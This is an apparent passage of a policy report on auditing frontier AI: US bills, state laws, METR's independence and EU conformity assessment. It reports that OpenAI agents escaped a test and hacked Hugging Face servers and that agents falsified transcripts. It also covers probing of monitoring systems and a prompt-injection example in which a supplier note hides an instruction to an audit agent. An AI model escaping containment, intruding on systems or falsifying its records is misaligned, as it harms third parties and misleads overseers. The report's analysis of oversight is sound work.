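Europe's stricter rules for medical devices left manufacturers queuing for too few notified bodies. The FRONTIER Act avoids such a queue by not requiring a very large developer to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work. The requirement therefore never takes effect if no applicant qualifies.

The bill also calls for a yearly report on the market from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Office would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, identify barriers to entry and evaluate how independent IVOs are from the AI industry. This would give Congress early warning of a shortage or of auditor capture, but the Under Secretary would gain no new power to deal with either.

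Organisations that promote AI auditing welcomed the July bill. Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for IVOs, praised it for licensing competing verifiers rather than writing one test method into law. Nat Purser, US policy director of AVERI, a nonprofit that works to establish audits of frontier AI, had been worried about an earlier discussion draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser found "strong auditing provisions" in the introduced bill but wanted further improvements.

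### What changed by December

Section 9 of the July text would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. Of these, only the Illinois law requires an annual audit, which Congress would have replaced with a federal audit that did not yet exist.

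In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations opposed that kind of exchange in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They urged Congress to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. They also asked for binding standards written by government and for mandatory, independent audits.

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and promised the full text later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, a change the advocacy groups wanted. It still relies on IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the leading Republican on the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

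### Illinois and other states

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The law firm Cooley describes the law, SB 315 (now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), as a move from disclosure to verification. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies.

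The Illinois audit resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. The developer hires a third party to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and report material deviations. Auditors must have appropriate expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version, and gives the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

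The two schemes would cover different sets of companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over the same period would need one under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois. Since the revised federal bill leaves stronger state laws in place, the largest developers could end up with an Illinois audit, a federal compliance audit and a federal IVO. One firm might be able to do both audits, which would save money but make the firm more dependent on a single client.

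Cooley warns developers that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. It suggests that companies review the role in audits of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. Developers that follow this advice will have a legitimate reason to be careful about what they write down, so auditors may find less in their files.

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit of compliance. The original 2025 version of another California bill, SB 813, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The FRONTIER Act instead offers legal protection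 to the verifier.

A developer that seeks certification for legal protection has a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under SB 813, a certifier's error could also have deprived an injured person of a claim against the developer. The attorney general's choice of certifiers would therefore have mattered at least as much as the Under Secretary's would under the FRONTIER Act.

### Auditing without generally accepted standards

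Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. Such standards exist for financial audits but largely not for audits of frontier AI. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, points out that researchers still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. The review by Davis and colleagues likewise found few references to established standards.

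The objection has less force against compliance audits. An auditor can use interviews, records and system logs to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the responsible manager saw the results and whether it delayed a release when its own rules required it to. Auditors of other management systems routinely do this kind of work, and it doesn't require a generally accepted measure of how dangerous a model is.

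An IVO does need something like that measure. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, estimate the harm, and compare that risk with benefits that might include new medicines or higher productivity. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer could then hire the one whose method gave the more favorable result, without anyone acting dishonestly.

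Fathom replies that the law should fix the goal and let licensed verifiers improve the methods, because any test written into a statute would soon be out of date. The bill partly supports this approach. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment, can convene expert panels on particular risks, and must revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete.

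This is a good argument against putting a test into the statute, but the minimum requirements still need to specify some shared tests. Without them, the Under Secretary will have trouble telling a weak IVO from a strong one until something goes wrong. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO with poor methods could keep its licence for years.

In 2021, New York City adopted a narrow law requiring audits of AI-powered hiring tools. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. New York's experience is weak evidence about the federal bills, which cover very different risks, but it does show that a legislature can require audits without making them useful.

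### The White House accord

The Trump administration has taken a faster route with the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that the administration's AI task force, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Without criteria, a developer could try to satisfy the request with a certifier of management systems, an accounting firm or a specialist evaluator. The results would hardly be comparable, since a management-systems certifier would examine the company's procedures and a specialist evaluator would examine its models. The short deadline also favours firms that already work with the developer, because a new auditor would need time to negotiate access. Those firms know the systems best, but they also have the most business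 with the developer to lose.

A critic in Fortune, who sells AI assurance and stands to gain if the government defines and demands such services, objected to the lack of criteria. The objection is still sound, because nobody can tell whether a developer has hired a suitable auditor without criteria for suitability.

The accord's voluntary status may matter little. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If developers already expect to need the administration's goodwill for a release, they have a reason to meet its deadline. But under an informal system, a rejected auditor has no licence to apply for and no decision to appeal, and the administration can change its expectations at any time.

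### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license the models themselves and, like the FRONTIER Act, use IVOs to assess them. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released the bill as a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three current proposals with bipartisan support.

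The best case for private licensing is that expertise is scarce and methods change quickly. Several competing IVOs can try different methods, hire specialists at market salaries and learn from one another's mistakes, while a single government team might miss the same kind of problem at every company. The government can also remove a bad verifier without dismantling the whole system. CDT sees value in outside assessors too, because their expertise and perspectives are more varied than those of a company's internal reviewers.

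Supporters of public inspection can answer with the Gujarat results. The developer would neither choose nor pay the government evaluator, so the evaluator would have no client to lose. Government evaluators who worked at several companies could also compare them, and the government would not have to rely on a private firm's account of what it had seen. ARI and its fellow signatories argue that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and cannot be left to set their own safety rules. Their letter does not settle whether auditors should be public or private, but letting each company select its own verifier leaves the company with some of the influence they object to.

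Neither side has a clear advantage in speed. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's timetable its biggest weakness, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The IVO system in the July FRONTIER Act could take as long. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to process applications. After the first IVO was licensed, a full year could pass before any developer had to retain one.

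Government evaluators would also have conflicts of interest. An evaluator who works in a company's offices for years may grow close to its staff, as the French subsidiary's auditors did with PIP, or may hope for a job there. Political superiors could press for a favourable finding on a model that the government wants to use, or for an unfavourable one on a company it dislikes. An IVO offers some protection against that pressure, but not much while the same government controls its licence.

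Foreign buyers may care about this more than Americans do. A foreign ministry might accept a report from a private American laboratory but distrust the same findings from a US government employee. If it knew that the Commerce Department could revoke the laboratory's licence, it might distrust the laboratory's report too.

IVOs could carry out the regular assessments while a small government team repeated a randomly chosen sample of their tests, using the same model and logs. The July FRONTIER Act already allows the Under Secretary to order repeat assessments, but it relies on developers and IVOs to carry them out. A public team would need far fewer experts than a full inspection service, and developers could not replace it with another assessor.

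## METR and the dispute over evaluators' independence

Any licensing scheme for AI auditors will have to draw on the small group of people who already know how to test frontier models. Some of the best known work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR studies AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It takes no fees from the companies it examines, so it avoids the main conflict of interest in Gujarat. In 2026 critics still questioned its independence because of its staff's beliefs, careers and family ties.

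### Who pays METR and what it gets to see

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and separated from it around the end of 2023. An early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements rather than audits, and said this work did not provide meaningful oversight.

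METR's recent work looks much more like auditing. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and evaluated new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It also sent staff to each company for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's own agents.

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. This public money from Britain and the EU could matter to a government that wants auditors to be independent of other states.

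METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder had written in an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

The companies let METR use their models for free, for its general research as well as for evaluations. They also control its access to everything that is not public. An evaluator that loses access has much less to publish, so a developer has some leverage over METR even without paying it a fee.

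METR probably got its best terms so far for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' step-by-step reasoning and review non-public evidence about how well the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the public report itself. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this access let METR draw a conclusion about the size of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

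Developers also have to trust METR with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to particular people inside the organisation. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### The Hugging Face investigation

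In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what had happened, a step that Platformer described as voluntary. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

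OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents' activity, and its staff answered their questions. The investigation was limited to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It did not cover several other subjects, including earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore say a good deal about what the agents had done, but could not say whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

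OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, including to its emphasis and tone. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because it tells readers whether the investigators thought a redacted passage mattered.

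The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. The report appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and a commenter there criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the level of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American air accidents.

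METR also had a conflict of interest that attracted less attention. On 26 June it had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents took part in the attack. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because an auditor may be reluctant to find something its earlier work missed. The conflict is less serious because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a different model, a research prototype the company never meant to release.

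### The charges against METR

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for three kinds of ties.

The first was to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. METR responded to general doubts about its independence by saying that it takes no funding from frontier developers, but that doesn't answer a charge about its outlook. Some of its donors, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on AI risk in particular and probably share the movement's concerns about AI. If this outlook biases METR at all, it should make METR too quick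 to see danger, whereas closeness to the companies would make it too slow.

Critics also pointed to staff moves, such as that of an Anthropic employee who had recently left to join METR. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes the data scientist Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI, which he reportedly left because it had become reluctant to publish negative findings about AI's economic effects. Former employees may still own shares in the developer or have friends there, though Cunningham's case suggests that some may instead arrive with a grievance. Moves from evaluators to developers are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient.

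The most personal charge was that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation soon afterwards. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. The dates support this, since the report came out on 26 August and Axios covered the appointment on 9 September. However, they do not show when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat, and an investigator who knew of such discussions would already have had a conflict. The reply also does not resolve the problem for future work, since METR now has to keep this investigator away from assessments of OpenAI or disclose the tie. Its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

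The charges in Curi's account are reasons to check METR's work, but none identifies a finding that METR got wrong. Checking is difficult because the companies control the evidence.

In a more general defence, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating what models can do. This is true, but the argument benefits the companies because it would excuse almost any tie between them and their evaluators.

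### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, says they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

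Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave him no further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. In an open letter on 8 October, the three researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They worried that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely about safety.

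OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three employees consider the official reasons pretexts and believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or working with outside researchers.

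The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a vague rule selectively. OpenAI did not cut off METR altogether. On 22 October METR published the results of its three-week search for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may affect what other OpenAI employees tell METR. Those employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator. Unless OpenAI explains which disclosures broke the rules, cautious employees will probably volunteer less information, and METR's funding from donors can't prevent that.

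### Conditions for working inside the companies

In September several AI chief executives called for evaluators to work inside frontier companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving them access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

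The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out five conditions for such arrangements. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run organisations that evaluate AI or hope to, and one works at METR, so they have a professional interest in good terms. The letter appeared after the Hugging Face investigation, so it could not have bound OpenAI, but its conditions are a convenient standard for comparison.

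| Condition in the letter | Terms of the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and make no payment that depends on the findings | OpenAI paid nothing. The investigators revised the emphasis and tone after its comments |
| Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, which may report disagreements | Staff from METR and Redwood wrote one joint report |
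| Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms. Redactions are temporary to negotiate and protect only listed interests, such as privacy and security | The report describes the terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
| Companies may not retaliate against evaluators, and funding continues after unflattering findings | METR did not need OpenAI's money, but it did need future access |
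| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | OpenAI supplied many unredacted transcripts, but several subjects were out of scope |

The payment condition is weaker than METR's own rule. A company could meet the letter's condition by paying an evaluator a flat fee, although Gujarat's experience suggests that who chooses the auditor matters too. The letter also has no condition about government ownership. Its protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, a gap that the dismissals at OpenAI exposed within weeks.

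Auditors with deep access to a company risk losing their independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Yet he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents.

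### Levels of assurance

The letter describes good working conditions, but readers of an audit also need to know how far to rely on its result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this. In its definition of frontier AI auditing, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and whether the way it builds and runs its models meets the standards that apply. The definition covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

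Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
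- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted. Auditors do not yet have the technical and organisational means to reach it.
- AAL-4, also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

The difference matters because an AI auditor at a low level could miss a deception like PIP's even if it had no conflict of interest.

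Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. A cooling-off period would address some of the complaints about METR's hiring, but it would also keep recent employees, who know the current systems best, out of auditing for a time. A long wait is a serious drawback in a field where methods can go out of date within a year. A better compromise may be to let new recruits start at once but keep them off work involving their former employer, although even that restriction would be difficult for an auditor with only a few large clients.

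Payment is a harder problem, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Donations, which fund METR, are one alternative, but donors can lose interest, and if every large developer were audited regularly, donors would be paying for the compliance of some very rich companies. A compulsory levy on developers, paid into a common pool as in Gujarat, would provide steadier money. A few developers might each contribute a large share of the pool, but none could withhold its money because it disliked a report.

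The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This nonprofit would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation, providing the outside check on auditors that Gujarat's old system lacked. The paper has 48 listed authors. Three are from METR, and many of the others work for organisations that might do the auditing. Their support for a body that could bar their own organisations from auditing counts in the proposal's favour.

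### Grading independence on three scales

The dispute over METR is mostly about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this focus is too narrow for audits of AI agents, especially when the auditors also use AI. An honest auditor might use the same model as the audited company and miss the same problems, or rely on records that the company could have changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

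| Grade | Who the auditor is | What its tools share with the audited system | What evidence it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | The same model, software tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the operator or provider could alter |
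| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a shared cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware, which also reveal fabrication at the source |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander reason, an adversary needs only one weak point to obtain an undeserved good report. They cite notified bodies as an example of grade 3 on the first scale, but manufacturers choose and pay most notified bodies, so by the scale's own wording these belong at grade 2.

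The second scale has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose that the audited system and the auditor's AI each miss a given fault with probability p, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If each has a 10 per cent chance of missing the fault and the misses are unrelated, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both will miss it 10 per cent of the time and the auditor adds nothing. Using models from different companies only partly reduces this overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, both would miss the fault about 5 per cent of the time.

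Their worked example is an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. Suppose a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent ignore a suspicious invoice. The company's internal audit team repeats the matching with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's ordinary logs.

The team gets 1 on the first scale because it belongs to the same company. It gets 0 on the second because the hidden instruction is likely to fool the second agent too. The logs get 1 on the third because an operator could have rewritten them. The overall grade is 0, the same as if the first agent had vouched for itself. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the second agent catches about a tenth of the faults of this kind that the first one missed, and the team reports 60 per cent of those. The audit therefore reveals only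 5.9 per cent of the faults the first agent missed, and none of the cases in which an operator has rewritten the logs.

Suppose an outside firm does the audit. It scores 2 on the first scale because the company pays it. It scores 3 on the other two because it uses another vendor's model and a fixed set of matching rules, and works from records produced on secure hardware. The overall grade is 2. The model predicts that this audit will reveal 77.3 per cent of the hidden-instruction faults and 90 per cent of the rewritten logs.

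Averaged over four kinds of fault, an internal team with independent tools and secure records finds 55.8 per cent of faults, while an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family and less secure records finds only 29.2 per cent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that these figures follow from assumptions and are not measurements of real audits. The results imply an assumption that a firm paid by the company it audits reports 90 per cent of what it finds. That looks generous, because auditors under Gujarat's old rules left most breaches of the particulate limit out of their reports. If company-paid AI auditors were anywhere near as lenient, the first scale would matter much more than it does in the model. The three separate numbers are also more useful than the single grade, which gives the outside firm with shared tools 0 overall even though it would find most rewritten logs.

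The Hugging Face investigation would probably get no more than 1 overall. METR was a separate organisation that took no payment, but it had no enforceable right of access, so 2 seems fair on the first scale. The evidence was weaker, since OpenAI held and supplied the records. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. As for tools, OpenAI gave the investigators unusually high usage limits for the data, which suggests its own models did some of the analysis. The grade would not rise if METR replaced every employee who has ties to effective altruism.

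### Whether competent auditors can be independent

The small-field defence can be turned into an argument against all outside auditing. On that argument, only people who have built or closely studied frontier models can judge them, nearly all of those people have ties to the developers, and so no competent auditor is ever independent.

The shortage behind this argument is real. Chiodo says an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting, especially because AI companies pay so much. A government inspectorate with fixed salary scales would find recruiting even harder.

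But the conclusion follows only if every tie matters equally. A former job at a developer gives an auditor useful knowledge but makes the auditor somewhat less independent of it. Shares in the developer or a promise of future work there add no knowledge, and rules can forbid them. An auditor can hand over a case involving a spouse's organisation if the auditing body has someone else who can do the work. METR's recent fundraising should make this easier than when it was smaller.

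Air accident investigation, the LessWrong commenter's comparison, works roughly this way. The NTSB brings the manufacturer's staff into an investigation because many of the engineers who know the aircraft work there. The NTSB directs the work, can compel evidence, and keeps the manufacturer out of the final analysis and the decision about probable cause. Its independence comes mostly from its legal powers and public budget, and it does not need every expert to be free of ties to the manufacturer.

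Specialist fields have failures too. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. They were competent, but the regulator did not supervise them closely enough. Aviation investigators can also learn from wreckage, flight recorders and decades of earlier accidents, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure.

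Even so, the aviation model suggests a practical way to use a small pool of experts. People with industry ties can help gather and explain the evidence, while others who have no stake in the company decide what it means and what to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a step in this direction. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for that work. It also cannot compel a company to let it in.

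## Who may assess AI systems under the EU AI Act

Unlike METR, some outside assessors have a legal role under the European Union's AI Act. The Act has different rules for who may assess AI systems and AI models. For systems with particular uses, such as recognising faces or ranking job applicants, it relies on the EU's existing product-safety arrangements and requires an outside assessor only in some cases. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can run evaluations itself or appoint experts to do so. A foreign assessor faces a legal barrier under the rules for systems but hardly any under the rules for models.

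### When the Act requires an outside assessor

Only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk need a conformity assessment. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a medical device, whose own safety law requires a third-party assessment. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must follow the procedure for its type of system. The amended rules are on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page.

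| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider may do it after fully applying harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
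| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

These rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards and the national systems for approving assessors were late.

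For most of the listed uses, no outside assessor has to examine the system before it goes on sale. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then declares that the software complies. ISO calls this first-party assessment. Authorities can still investigate the software once it is on sale.

Biometric systems are the main exception. In principle, their providers can also assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management,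 by October 2026. The standards for matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy were still in development.

Unless those standards arrive or the Commission adopts common specifications instead, a notified body will have to assess every new biometric system from December 2027. This gives providers a reason to launch early, because a system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

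When a biometric system that needs a notified body is meant for police forces, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a public market surveillance authority takes that role, so the provider cannot choose a more lenient assessor.

For AI in products, the Act adds its own requirements to the existing assessment. A notified body examining a diagnostic device would also check the data behind its AI model and the arrangements for human oversight. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option for products containing AI if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

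Jacobs and colleagues argue that this borrowing from older laws produces a risk classification that gives too little weight to risks specific to AI. Whether a product's AI counts as high-risk depends on whether the older law requires a third party to assess the product, and legislators often set that requirement with mechanical or electrical hazards in mind. Two products containing the same model could therefore face quite different checks.

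### How a laboratory becomes a notified body

A laboratory or certifier applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. The applicant must specify which types of AI system it wants to assess, using a list of codes that the Omnibus added to the Act. The codes cover uses, such as emotion recognition, and technologies, such as image processing or generative AI. Designation covers only the types for which it is granted.

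The authority checks the applicant against the Act's requirements. A certificate from the national accreditation body is the simplest evidence, but the applicant may submit other documents. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work, and the Commission adds it to a public list.

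The notifying authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt and, if the member state fails to act, withdraw the designation itself. The Commission's power matters because a provider may choose any notified body in the Union, so one careless authority could otherwise give a weak assessor access to the whole European market.

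The European Commission's *Article 31* page sets out what a notified body must be and do:

- It must be a legal entity established under the national law of a member state.
- It must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system.
- The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that might conflict with their independence. They may use such systems where the body's own operations require it.
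- It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, and enough expertise of its own to judge work it gives to others.
- It must keep what it learns confidential, except from the notifying authority.
- It must carry liability insurance, unless the member state accepts liability or does the assessment itself.

The article strictly limits the assessor's involvement in the system's design and its commercial ties to competitors, but it does not stop the provider from choosing and paying the assessor. It protects secrecy and gives the assessor no right to publish. The assessor must be a company under the law of an EU member state, but the article contains no ownership test, so its shareholders can be anywhere.

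Most providers under the Act can choose their assessor, but the Omnibus removes that choice in a few cases. The Gujarat reform also stopped companies from choosing their assessors. For example, a provider might build an emotion-recognition system on its own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform. If the system needs a third-party assessment, the provider must apply to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

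### How many bodies have qualified

The AI Act appears to have had no, or almost no, designated notified bodies in late 2026. The rules on designation had applied since August 2025, but many governments were slow to set up the authorities that carry them out. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Omnibus, listed delays in designating assessors among the problems it was meant to solve.

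National arrangements vary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus made its communications commissioner both notifying authority and market surveillance authority, while Finland divided the work among several bodies. Germany's law implementing the Act cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026. That month, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, called in its press release *KI-MIG* for effective notification procedures to be set up quickly. Its members would profit from the assessment work, but they also know how long the preparations take.

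Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation might not begin until early 2027, after the EU and national governments had adopted further implementing rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB warned of bottlenecks, which the medical device sector had already experienced after the PIP breast implant scandal.

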